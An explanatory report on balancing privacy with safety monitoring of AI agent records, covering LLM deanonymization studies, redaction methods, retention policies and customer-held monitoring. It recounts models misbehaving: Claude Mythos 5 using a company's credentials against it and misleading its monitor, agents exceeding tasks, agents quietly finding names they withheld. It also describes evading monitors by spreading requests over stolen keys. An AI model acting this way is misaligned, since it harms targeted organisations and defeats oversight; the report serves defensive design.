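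Lermen, Swanson and colleagues automated the process in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026). Their software extracts identifying details from a text, searches for people who match and compares the best candidates. It identified 9 of 33 scientists in the same interviews and linked pseudonymous accounts on Hacker News and Reddit. Older methods needed structured data, such as a table of film ratings, but this one works on ordinary writing and does work that would take a human investigator hours.

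Anthropic's interviews don't come with the speakers' real identities, so nobody can tell how many speakers an attacker failed to identify. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, therefore created 822 artificial interviews based on public facts about real people who had answered questions on Reddit under their own identities. They left out direct identifiers and asked AI agents to name the speakers. The five best configurations named 47% to 48% correctly. Three open models identified 15% to 28% without web search, using what they had learned in training.

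Wen and Li then masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of interviews whose speakers the agents had identified. At least one agent still identified the speaker in 85.3% of these interviews. Replacing identifying details with plausible false ones worked better, halving the agents' average accuracy, although several models treated the contradictions as transcription errors.

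An attacker can also use an agent's confidence to tell which names are probably correct. For the six strongest configurations with web search, 18% to 45% of all proposed names were correct, compared with 89% to 97% of those proposed with high confidence. A thief with an archive of masked transcripts could have an agent work through it and look only at the high-confidence names.

These figures overstate the risk to someone like Aoife. The people in *AgentDoxx* had public profiles, and the 85.3% covers only interviews that agents could identify before masking. Wen and Li verified 43 matches in Anthropic's 1,250 real interviews, or 3.4%. Most people mentioned in a mailbox have left fewer traces online than an author or a scientist. Aoife's colleagues, though, could recognise her from the Larch review without any search.

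In the same research, when Wen and Li instructed agents to respect privacy, average accuracy fell from 75.1% to 21.6%. Yet in 37% of the replies that withheld the name, the agent had already found it during its search. A monitor that reads masked transcripts should therefore have no web access. Otherwise it could identify people without reporting it, and its search queries could send private details to another company.

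### Rewriting instead of masking

Language models can also hide identifying context. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) presents a method called AURA. First, a model with web search works out which facts in a transcript could identify the speaker. A model then rewrites the text repeatedly until it can no longer infer those facts, and the software records which passages changed. Finally, a model writes several new versions of only those passages, and AURA selects the one that reveals least. If versions tie, AURA selects the one that preserves the most useful content.

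AURA was tested on 53 of Anthropic's interviews, all of which an agent had already linked to a person or a small group. After Presidio had removed names and other standard identifiers, three attacking models still identified between 26 and 40 speakers. An earlier method based on language models reduced this to between 10 and 12. AURA's main versions reduced it to between 0 and 7 and kept 72% to 76% of the useful content.

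"Useful" here means useful to a researcher who wants to connect people's opinions with their backgrounds. A monitor looks for other things. Changing "chemotherapy" to "a medical appointment" would protect Aoife without harming a search for fraud, but changing the name of an explosive ingredient to "a chemical" could hide what the monitor was looking for. Rewritten text is also poor evidence of what an agent did, because some of the original words are gone. AURA is better suited to transcripts that a company wants to share with researchers than to millions of records it wants to search for attacks.

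### What masking hides from a monitor

The manager in the inbox example might tell the agent to send Aoife the new meeting date, and the agent might send it to Eva instead. If the software has changed every name to PERSON, a monitor can't see the mistake, because the agent appears to have emailed a person as instructed. If each name has its own stand-in, the monitor would see an instruction to write to PERSON_1 and a message to PERSON_2.

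Replacing names with stand-ins depends on the software recognising that "Aoife", "Aoife Brennan" and her email address belong to the same person. If it gives them different stand-ins, an email sent to the right person looks misdirected. If it gives two people called Aoife the same stand-in, a reviewer can't tell when an email meant for one went to the other.

Masking credentials causes a similar problem because it can hide where an agent got them. An agent that logs in with the password its user provided is doing its job, while one that logs in with a password it found in someone's email may be breaking in. If both passwords appear as SECRET, the two logs look the same. Claude Mythos 5 used a security company's own credentials against it. A monitor reading a masked transcript could see this only if the same placeholder replaced the credentials where the model obtained them and where it used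 them.

Masking addresses can also remove evidence. A phishing email often comes from an address that differs from a bank's real one by a single character, and replacing it with a general label would hide the difference. The first scan in Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts looked for public IP addresses and web addresses, so it could have failed if software had already masked them. A provider could avoid this by first recording useful properties of each address, such as whether it is public or closely resembles a known bank's.

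Neither OpenAI nor Li and colleagues measured how much redaction weakens detection. OpenAI checked whether Privacy Filter finds identifiers, while Li and colleagues checked whether the text remains useful for research. In the closest result from Anthropic, the monitor misled by Mythos 5's reasoning flagged about 1% of the model's actions in the package incident, but about 50% once researchers had removed that reasoning. This result gives no reason to expect a similar gain from masking names or passwords, which rarely contain an argument that could mislead a monitor.

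A provider could fairly easily measure how much masking reduces detection by running the same monitor on original and masked copies of transcripts with known attacks, at the same false-positive rate, and comparing how many attacks it catches in each. It should test names, credentials and addresses separately, since an average could hide a large drop in detection from masking one of them.

### How widely to use the same stand-in

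Consistent stand-ins preserve the links between events, but they also let a reader combine facts about a person. One record might show that PERSON_1 works on Larch, and another that PERSON_1 has started chemotherapy and has a child at a particular school. Each fact reduces the number of people PERSON_1 could be.

The provider can limit this by choosing how widely to reuse each stand-in. If numbering restarts in every session, a monitor can follow the agent through one task but can't link that task to the next. Using the same stand-ins across a customer's sessions would let the monitor find an attack that someone had split into small requests. Using the same ones across all customers could reveal one stolen key in several accounts, but would make it easiest to build a profile of Aoife.

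Limits on linking records can differ by type of data. A stolen access key reveals little about anyone's private life, so there is a good case for linking access keys across customers, while the replacements for names could restart with each session. The provider can link access keys without storing them by using a *keyed hash*, which turns the same input into the same random-looking code every time. Someone who steals the codes can't check guesses against them without the provider's secret key. With an ordinary hash, a thief could calculate the code for every email address at Aoife's company and see which one matched.

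### When to redact

The order of operations determines who sees the original text and whether anyone can ever return to it.

| Redaction takes place | Who or what can still read the original | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Before storage | Nobody, once the live session is over | Later searches can't recover what the software masked |
| After storage, before automated review | Staff or systems with access to the separate originals | The monitor may miss attacks that depend on names, keys or addresses |
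| After automated review, before human review | The monitor, and staff who get approval | The provider still holds the full text, which someone could steal or a court could demand |

Redacting before storage gives the strongest protection, and OpenAI lists it among the intended uses of Privacy Filter. But nobody can restore text that the software masks by mistake, so a later review may fail because of a redaction choice made months earlier. Over-redaction is a real risk. Judge Wang called the first redacted version of the 20 million ChatGPT conversations unusable. The software may also mask too little, and the provider may then wrongly treat the records as anonymous and guard them less carefully.

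For short-term monitoring, redacting just before human review seems the best default. Software can use the full text, and most records will expire without anyone reading them. If a classifier flagged the manager's session because of the phishing email, the reviewer would see that email in full, including its links and sender. Aoife's message would appear with her name and illness hidden. If the reviewer suspected that the agent had leaked her message, they could ask to see the unredacted version.

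Passwords and access keys are a reasonable exception because a thief could use them immediately. The provider should replace them with keyed codes before storage, provided a live monitor has already checked how the agent used them. The provider should also redact records a second time if it keeps them for longer. Once a reviewer has confirmed an attack, the provider still needs the details of the attack but no longer needs unrelated personal information, such as a stranger's diagnosis.

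### Reporting patterns instead of conversations

A provider can sometimes avoid showing individual records to anyone. Anthropic's Clio, a system for studying how people use Claude, extracts general patterns from conversations and leaves out private details. A pattern must cover a minimum number of conversations or customers before it appears in the results, and an automated check looks for information about individuals or small groups. When Anthropic uses Clio to study usage, its employees can't open the raw conversations.

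An analyst might learn from such a system that many people use agents to sort their email, without learning anything about Aoife. The system could also reveal a new kind of fraud once enough people were attempting it, so the provider could build a classifier for it. But the minimum group size that protects Aoife also hides rare events. The six runs with break-ins that Anthropic found in July 2026 could easily fall below the minimum, and an analyst who saw only a general pattern couldn't tell which company to warn.

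Aggregate analysis restricts what people see, but the conversations must be stored while the software reads them, and the provider still has to decide how long to keep them.

### Controls on human reviewers

Redaction will always miss something, so who can access the records matters as much as what they contain. Since June 2026, Anthropic has required customers who use its most capable models to let it keep data for 30 days. Its article *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes the controls on that data and refers readers to a white paper, *Security and Privacy Design of Anthropic Data Retention and Review*, for the threats the company considered and further detail.

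By default, no employee can read the conversations. Only a small group of approved reviewers can open one, and only through a controlled process, for instance after an automated system flags it. A log records every access, and the reviewers can't suppress or change the entries.

Some customers can see these entries. According to Anthropic's *Access Transparency*, eligible organisations receive an entry for each message that an employee views, usually within two business days. The entry includes the time, the employee's department, a reason and the message's ID, but not the employee's name. The permitted reasons for viewing content are a safety or policy investigation and an incident affecting the customer. Two other reasons cover keeping content for longer, either in a policy investigation or as evidence for a child safety report.

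Anthropic also offers a test version of a signed log to which it can only add entries. Customers can check on their own computers that an entry is in the log and that nobody has removed or altered earlier ones. This is good protection against someone tampering with the log later to hide a view of customer content, but it can't prove that every view was logged. For that, customers have to trust Anthropic's statement that all its internal tools for reading their content create an entry.

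Customers can also encrypt stored data with a key they control. If Anthropic needs to preserve some of that data for an investigation, it re-encrypts it with a different key so that the customer can't end the investigation by withdrawing theirs. The customer also receives an entry about this.

If Aoife's employer had signed up and ran the agent through Anthropic's API, it would learn that a reviewer had opened a message. By matching the ID number with its own logs, it could find the request and see that it contained her email. It could then tell her, which no one else could do. The entry wouldn't show which of the emails in that request the reviewer had read.

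However, the coverage has large gaps. It excludes Cowork, Claude for Work, consumer accounts, stored files, Claude on Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Foundry, and the version of Claude that Google manages. If the manager had used Cowork, the employer would receive no entry. Automated reading doesn't create entries either, even though software reads far more records than people do. The feature also only records access, without reducing the reasons Anthropic may look.

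### Publishing a redacted transcript

Publication requires the most thorough redaction, since nobody can restrict or log access to a public file. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic promised that within a week it would release a "lightly redacted" transcript of the run in which Mythos 5 published its malicious package. It withheld the other transcripts at the time to protect the organisations that Claude had attacked. Anthropic's September analysis linked to the public transcript.

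Light redaction might not be enough for records like those of the four Opus 4.7 runs, in which the real company had the same name as the fictional target. Masking the real company's name would not hide it if the instructions still contained the fictional target's name. Anthropic would have to replace both names with the same stand-in so that readers could understand the mistake. It would also have to remove the web addresses, customer data and product descriptions that Claude encountered, because an agent with a search engine could use any of them to identify the company.

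A published transcript lets outside researchers check a company's account of an incident, and this one lets them examine how the model explained away evidence that it was on the real internet. But the company can't take the transcript back if someone later identifies a person in it. Wen and Li point out that data that seems anonymous when released can become identifiable as more information appears elsewhere, so redaction should go further than today's tests require, to allow for better search agents.

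## Monitoring records that the provider does not hold

A provider can monitor records without holding them if its software scans them in storage that the customer controls. Anthropic and OpenAI built such systems in 2026, after banks and other regulated customers objected to Anthropic's attempt to keep their data for 30 days. With these systems, fewer people outside Aoife Brennan's company could read her message about chemotherapy. But the customer has to do most of the investigating, even when its own staff or agents caused the alert.

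### From the 30-day rule to customer-held storage

By April 2026 Anthropic had finished an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. On 9 June the company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, and required that their prompts and outputs be kept for 30 days. It has since applied this rule to their successors, and calls all of these models *Covered Models*.

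The rule changed little for consumers and most businesses, because Anthropic already kept their data. It mainly affected customers with zero data retention (ZDR), who had to give up ZDR for work with the new models. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* described the rule as overriding earlier zero-retention agreements, which is true only for the new models. Customers kept ZDR for older models and could turn on storage in one workspace without affecting the rest of their account. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud platform, the stored data stayed with the cloud company.

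Anthropic gave *best-of-N jailbreaking* as an example of why it needed records of more than one request. In this attack, someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. A monitor that checks one request at a time can't detect that the request is part of a series.

*Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos* quotes the security chiefs of two customers, Databricks (a data company) and Stripe (a payments company), praising the rule. But Anthropic later acknowledged in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that many customers, especially in regulated industries, had found it difficult to use models that required data retention.

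The objections Anthropic describes are mostly about who holds the data. A bank that lets another company store sensitive records may have to notify its own clients and change its contracts. Some firms must also follow rules on who may see legally privileged documents, unpublished financial information or reports on drug safety, so they wanted their own trained staff to review any flagged conversation. Cutting the retention period from 30 days to 10 would not have solved either problem.

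On 19 August OpenAI previewed *Private Safety Processing* (PSP), which it presented as a way to keep offering ZDR for its most capable models. OpenAI noted, without naming Anthropic, that some recent deployments had required customers to let their provider keep sensitive content. OpenAI also wanted to detect patterns across requests, including attackers coordinating several accounts and agents continuing to act after being told to stop.

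Anthropic announced *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* (EFS) alongside Fable 5.1 on 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Work on EFS must have started earlier, though the timing looks like a response to OpenAI. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that eight members of a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks had spent months on the design with Anthropic. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, spoke of hundreds of hours of talks with customers, according to TechFeed's summary of a CNBC report.

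EFS entered public beta in late November (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*). Press accounts differed on how far Anthropic had retreated. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) described the company as backing away from its requirement after pushback. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) has the more accurate verb, because 30-day retention is still the default.

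### Which rule applies to whom

In early December 2026, the Covered Models are Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 and the Mythos models with the same numbers. All other Claude models stay on each customer's existing terms. Anthropic's *Covered Models* and the company's API documentation together give these rules:

| Customer | Records from Covered Models |
|---|---|
| Consumer subscribers | Anthropic stores them on its usual consumer terms |
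| Businesses without ZDR | At least 30 days' storage, then automatic deletion |
| Businesses with ZDR that turn on retention for one workspace | 30 days' storage in that workspace only |
| Businesses using EFS | Records go to storage that the customer controls |
| Businesses with temporary ZDR | No stored prompts or responses, for Fable models used in the customer's own internal applications |

In the second and third rows, Anthropic can keep records for longer if a safety investigation or a legal duty requires it.

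Temporary ZDR is meant to last until eligible customers can move to EFS. It is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own argument that checking each request and then discarding it isn't enough. Anthropic has in effect accepted weaker monitoring of selected customers for a few months. Limiting the exception to internal applications reduces the risk, since a customer such as a bank knows its own employees, but it does little against someone with a stolen key. The live classifiers still run, and Anthropic can withdraw the exception if someone misuses it.

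OpenAI's documentation contains no equivalent 30-day rule for its most capable models. Approved customers can have ordinary ZDR or ZDR with PSP, which requires them to set up their own storage. Neither company's system covers consumer accounts. If the manager in the inbox example used a private subscription, Aoife's message would fall under the consumer terms.

### The path of one record

Suppose that Aoife's employer uses EFS and runs the inbox agent on its own computers. Her message would pass through these steps:

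1. The agent sends the message to Claude as part of a request. Live classifiers check the request and the reply.
2. The prompt and the reply go to the employer's cloud account, and the employer's key encrypts them. After the transfer, neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy.
3. Monitoring software reads the stored records together with others from the same period and looks for patterns.
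4. If it finds one, it creates a *Safety Case*, an alert that contains no prompts or responses.
5. The employer's security team collects the case from its cloud storage or through an API, looks up the conversations in its own records and decides what to do.

PSP is similar up to the alert. The customer then receives the full alert, and OpenAI receives only its category and severity.

| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | ZDR with Private Safety Processing |
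|---|---|---|
| Storage | Customer's Amazon or Google cloud account, with Microsoft to follow | Infrastructure that the customer controls |
| Encryption keys | Customer's, if it chooses this option | Not specified for customer storage |
| Scanning software | Run by Anthropic, or by Amazon or Google on the platforms they manage | Run by OpenAI |
| Period scanned | A "rolling window" of unstated length | Unstated |
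| What the provider's staff learn | Unstated, though flags go directly to the customer | Category and severity |
| Investigation | Customer | Customer |
| Appeal | None described | Customer can choose to send evidence to OpenAI |

The "unstated" entries are based on the two launch announcements and the companies' general retention documentation. OpenAI has since produced a technical white paper on PSP, and its documentation refers readers there for more detail.

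The missing retention period matters because it determines which patterns the software can find. Anthropic requires 30 days for the same models elsewhere, so that would be a natural choice for EFS, but The Stack reports that customers can store the data under their own retention policies. If those policies could delete everything after a day, the software couldn't recognise a three-week campaign, so Anthropic presumably sets a minimum.

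EFS consists of three options that a customer can turn on separately: storage in the customer's cloud, encryption with the customer's keys, and fully automated review. A company that says it "uses EFS" may therefore still have its records on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic doesn't charge for any of the options, but the customer pays its cloud company for storing the records and for every read, write and transfer.

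Pogorelec reports that Safety Cases cover both misuse by people and agents that go beyond what their users intended, for example by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database. The software also looks for offensive cyber and biological work and for signs that someone has stolen a customer's credentials.

Under EFS, Anthropic's hosted agents won't run, and the API rejects new batches of delayed requests. Other features still work but aren't covered by EFS, including Anthropic's connector for external tools, which lets Claude call another company's server directly. According to Anthropic, data that passes through the connector follows the standard retention policy. That data might include Aoife's message if the employer's developers used the connector to reach the mailbox.

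Anthropic may keep flagged sessions for up to 2 years even under ZDR, and its documentation doesn't exempt EFS, which could undo much of the benefit of EFS. Yet Pogorelec reports that Anthropic keeps no copies under EFS and that its staff can't review the conversations. The retention clause may be left over from the older arrangement. If it does apply to EFS, one mistaken flag could put Aoife's message back on Anthropic's servers for up to 2 years. A customer should settle this in its contract before relying on EFS.

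### OpenAI's fallback modes

When OpenAI withdraws a customer's ZDR for particular models, the customer's data falls under one of two modes that OpenAI describes.

In *Private Retention with Private Safety Processing*, formerly "Eyes Off", OpenAI keeps customer content in encrypted monitoring logs on infrastructure it manages. For at least some API features, these logs may hold flagged content and a sample of other requests. Software reads the logs, and people may read them only if the law requires it. OpenAI can impose this mode without suspecting the customer of anything.

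*Safety Retention*, the exception for "severe risk activity", is harder to impose. It lets OpenAI's staff read content that classifiers flag and doesn't change how anything else is stored.

If the manager's session were falsely flagged, Private Retention would keep Aoife's message on OpenAI's infrastructure, where normally only software would read it. Under Safety Retention, an OpenAI employee might read it. Private Retention is therefore better for her after a flag, but it is also easier to impose and can cover unflagged sessions.

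It isn't clear who can decrypt the logs in Private Retention. In August OpenAI described a planned option that would store content on its servers, encrypted with the customer's keys, which its staff would not have. The documentation for Private Retention mentions encryption but not who holds the keys. If a law can require a human at OpenAI to read the logs, though, someone must be able to decrypt them. A customer worried about court orders would need to find out whether the customer or OpenAI can do this.

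### What the provider's software can see

Encryption protects a record in storage, but the scanning software has to decrypt the text to read it. During that time the decrypted text is in the computer's memory, where someone who controls the computer or the software could copy it. The customer can use their key to cut off later access, but not to limit what the software does with a record while reading it.

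Tetali's *Improving Safety with Privacy* discusses technical ways to enforce such limits. Tetali leads a team at OpenAI that builds privacy-preserving infrastructure. *Confidential computing* runs a program in a protected part of a processor's memory that even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read. *Remote attestation* gives an outsider signed evidence of exactly which program is running there. Together they could let a bank check that the scanner reading its records is a version its own experts have approved, and that this version can send out only alerts.

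Software updates make this harder. Tetali lists them among the challenges, along with appeals and incidents. Attackers change their methods, so a provider has to change its detectors, perhaps every week. Attestation can prove that a new version is running, but not that it keeps data as private as the last one did. The customer has to inspect each update, pay someone to do so, or trust the provider again. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, similarly thought that PSP's architecture was feasible and that the difficulty lay in verifying it, according to CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026).

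The narrow alert protects privacy by limiting how much the provider can learn from it. If OpenAI used 20 categories and 5 levels of severity, an alert would have 100 possible values. That is less than 7 bits of information, about as much as a single typed character, and too little to reproduce a message about chemotherapy. A provider could still learn a good deal by adding very specific categories, such as one for a particular company's merger plans, so an outside check should cover the list of categories as well as the program.

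### New questions about old records

Anthropic's July 2026 review depended on searching old transcripts and reading the results. When customers store the records, a provider might still be able to run a new detector on them, as long as the records haven't expired and the contract allows it. The announcements of EFS and PSP don't mention such searches.

Even if they are possible, Anthropic would receive only alerts, and new detectors tend to produce many false ones. Under EFS, software could sift the alerts, as Claude did in Anthropic's search of its internal transcripts, but no Anthropic employee could open a customer's transcript to check the software's interpretation. Anthropic would depend on customers to report which alerts were correct.

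The same restriction slows the improvement of existing detectors. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic doesn't use EFS data to train models or classifiers. That is a sensible promise to a customer such as a bank, but it means the most sophisticated attacks on business customers may never become training examples. Anthropic would have to build its detectors from consumer chats, its own tests and whatever customers choose to share. Unless a customer shared a transcript, Anthropic also couldn't restart a model partway through it to find out why the model misbehaved, as it did with its own incidents.

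Gogia said in August that the two companies disagreed over evidence, with Anthropic wanting enough content to investigate a case and OpenAI willing to keep the alert and leave the details of the case with the customer. Anthropic has since largely adopted OpenAI's position for customers who choose EFS. If the incidents Anthropic found in July had happened in a customer's records under EFS, it would have needed the customer's help to establish the facts.

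### Attacks spread over several customers

Customer-held storage is weakest against an attacker who uses many accounts. If a monitor raises an alert after five suspicious requests in one customer's records, an attacker with keys stolen from ten customers can send three through each, 30 in total, without triggering an alert. The activist in Anthropic's September report spread the attack in much the same way by rotating between stolen keys.

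Both companies cite activity that spans accounts as a reason for building these systems. However, their announcements don't explain how the software would link different customers' accounts, whose records sit in separate stores under separate keys. The scanner could send the provider a keyed hash of certain details, such as the address of a server under attack. The provider could then notice the same hash coming from ten customers without learning the address. This would send more data out of the customer's storage and would need a rule about which details to hash.

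Account data can also help, because the provider still knows when each key is in use and normally which network addresses the requests come from. A key that is suddenly used from another continent is suspicious regardless of what the requests contain. Under its older ZDR agreements, Anthropic also keeps the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its policies. Ten accounts with the same unusual scores on the same afternoon would be worth investigating, though an attacker who keeps each request harmless would produce no unusual scores.

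On Amazon Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company runs the safeguards and all the data stays in its environment. An attacker with stolen keys on both platforms would therefore face two monitors in addition to Anthropic's, and the two cloud companies would have no obvious way to compare what their monitors found.

### When the customer ignores the alert

Most customers who ignore an alert will do so without bad intentions. At the rates in the earlier invented example, a customer with 10,000 sessions a day would receive about ten false alerts a day and, if harm were spread evenly, one correct alert. Real attacks are concentrated in a few accounts, so many customers would see only false alerts for months, and their staff would learn to close them quickly. A provider that reviewed alerts from all its customers would see enough correct ones to stay attentive.

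The large banks that shaped EFS have security teams who already watch for insider threats, but a 20-person company may have nobody to read a Safety Case.

In other cases the customer has a reason not to act on an alert. Suppose the employer's agent breaks into a supplier's server while trying to finish a task. Under the 30-day rule, a flagged transcript could reach a reviewer at Anthropic, who has no loyalty to the employer and might warn the supplier. Under EFS, the employer gets the alert and holds the transcript, and telling anyone would mean admitting liability. Similarly, if a company was set up to commit fraud, the alerts about its crimes would go to the company itself.

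OpenAI partly addresses this by keeping the alert's category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to take action against the customer. It could cut off a customer after repeated severe alerts, even if the customer never replied. Anthropic's usage policy and live classifiers apply regardless of what a customer does with its Safety Cases, but its announcement doesn't specify whether the company sees the cases or what happens when a customer leaves one unanswered. A deadline for responding to the most serious cases would be simple to add.

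Acting on only a category and a severity is also risky, because an innocent customer could lose access over a false alarm. OpenAI's answer is to let the customer investigate with its own records and, if it appeals, choose which ones to share. This gives honest customers a way to clear themselves, but a dishonest customer could send only the records that help its case, and OpenAI has no copy to check them against. If the customer refuses to send anything because the records contain privileged legal advice, OpenAI has to decide based on the alert alone.

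Incident-reporting laws may also work less well, because their deadlines start only when the developer learns of an incident. A developer that receives only the label "cyber attack, high severity" may not have enough information to recognise an incident, and a customer that does may have no duty to report it.

### What changes for third parties

Whether EFS gives Aoife more privacy depends on what her employer used before. Compared with the 30-day rule, EFS moves her message from an AI company she may never have heard of to her own employer, whose systems already contain the original email. She also knows whom to ask if she wants the copy erased. Compared with ordinary ZDR, EFS adds a stored copy. The same is true of PSP with customer storage.

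The new copy also changes who inside the company can find her diagnosis. Her original email is in her manager's mailbox, but a security team that investigates alerts across the whole company may be able to open the monitoring record, which also contains the agent's copies of her message. A good setup would restrict access to those records at least as tightly as access to the mailbox. Both companies leave this to the customer, but the provider still decides what its software looks for, so it could share responsibility as a controller.

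"Customer-held" data may be held by a company unknown to the people the data concerns, because many businesses use Claude through another company's software. If a hospital buys a scheduling tool from a software firm, that firm may be the customer in Anthropic's terms, and the patients' records could end up in the firm's cloud account. Anthropic is working with software companies so that their eligible clients can use EFS. One of them, Snowflake, says its customers will keep the data under their own keys, though smaller vendors may not offer this.

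Published customer reactions to EFS have been favourable, but they come from companies that helped design it or plan to sell products with it. Wells Fargo stresses that its logs stay in its own environment under its own keys, and Stripe, which had also praised the 30-day rule, likes having the logs in its own Amazon account. These comments are about who holds the logs, which customers can check for themselves, and aren't evidence that the software finds attacks.

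Neither company gives a detection rate, a false-alarm rate or the result of an outside audit in its announcement or general retention documentation. Customers can do some of the testing themselves. A bank's security team could have an agent carry out a mock attack over several days and sessions and see whether an alert arrives. It could then repeat the test with longer gaps between the steps to learn how far back the software checks. No single customer can test whether the provider would notice the same attack spread over ten customers, so the provider or an independent evaluator would have to run that test with several customers' consent.
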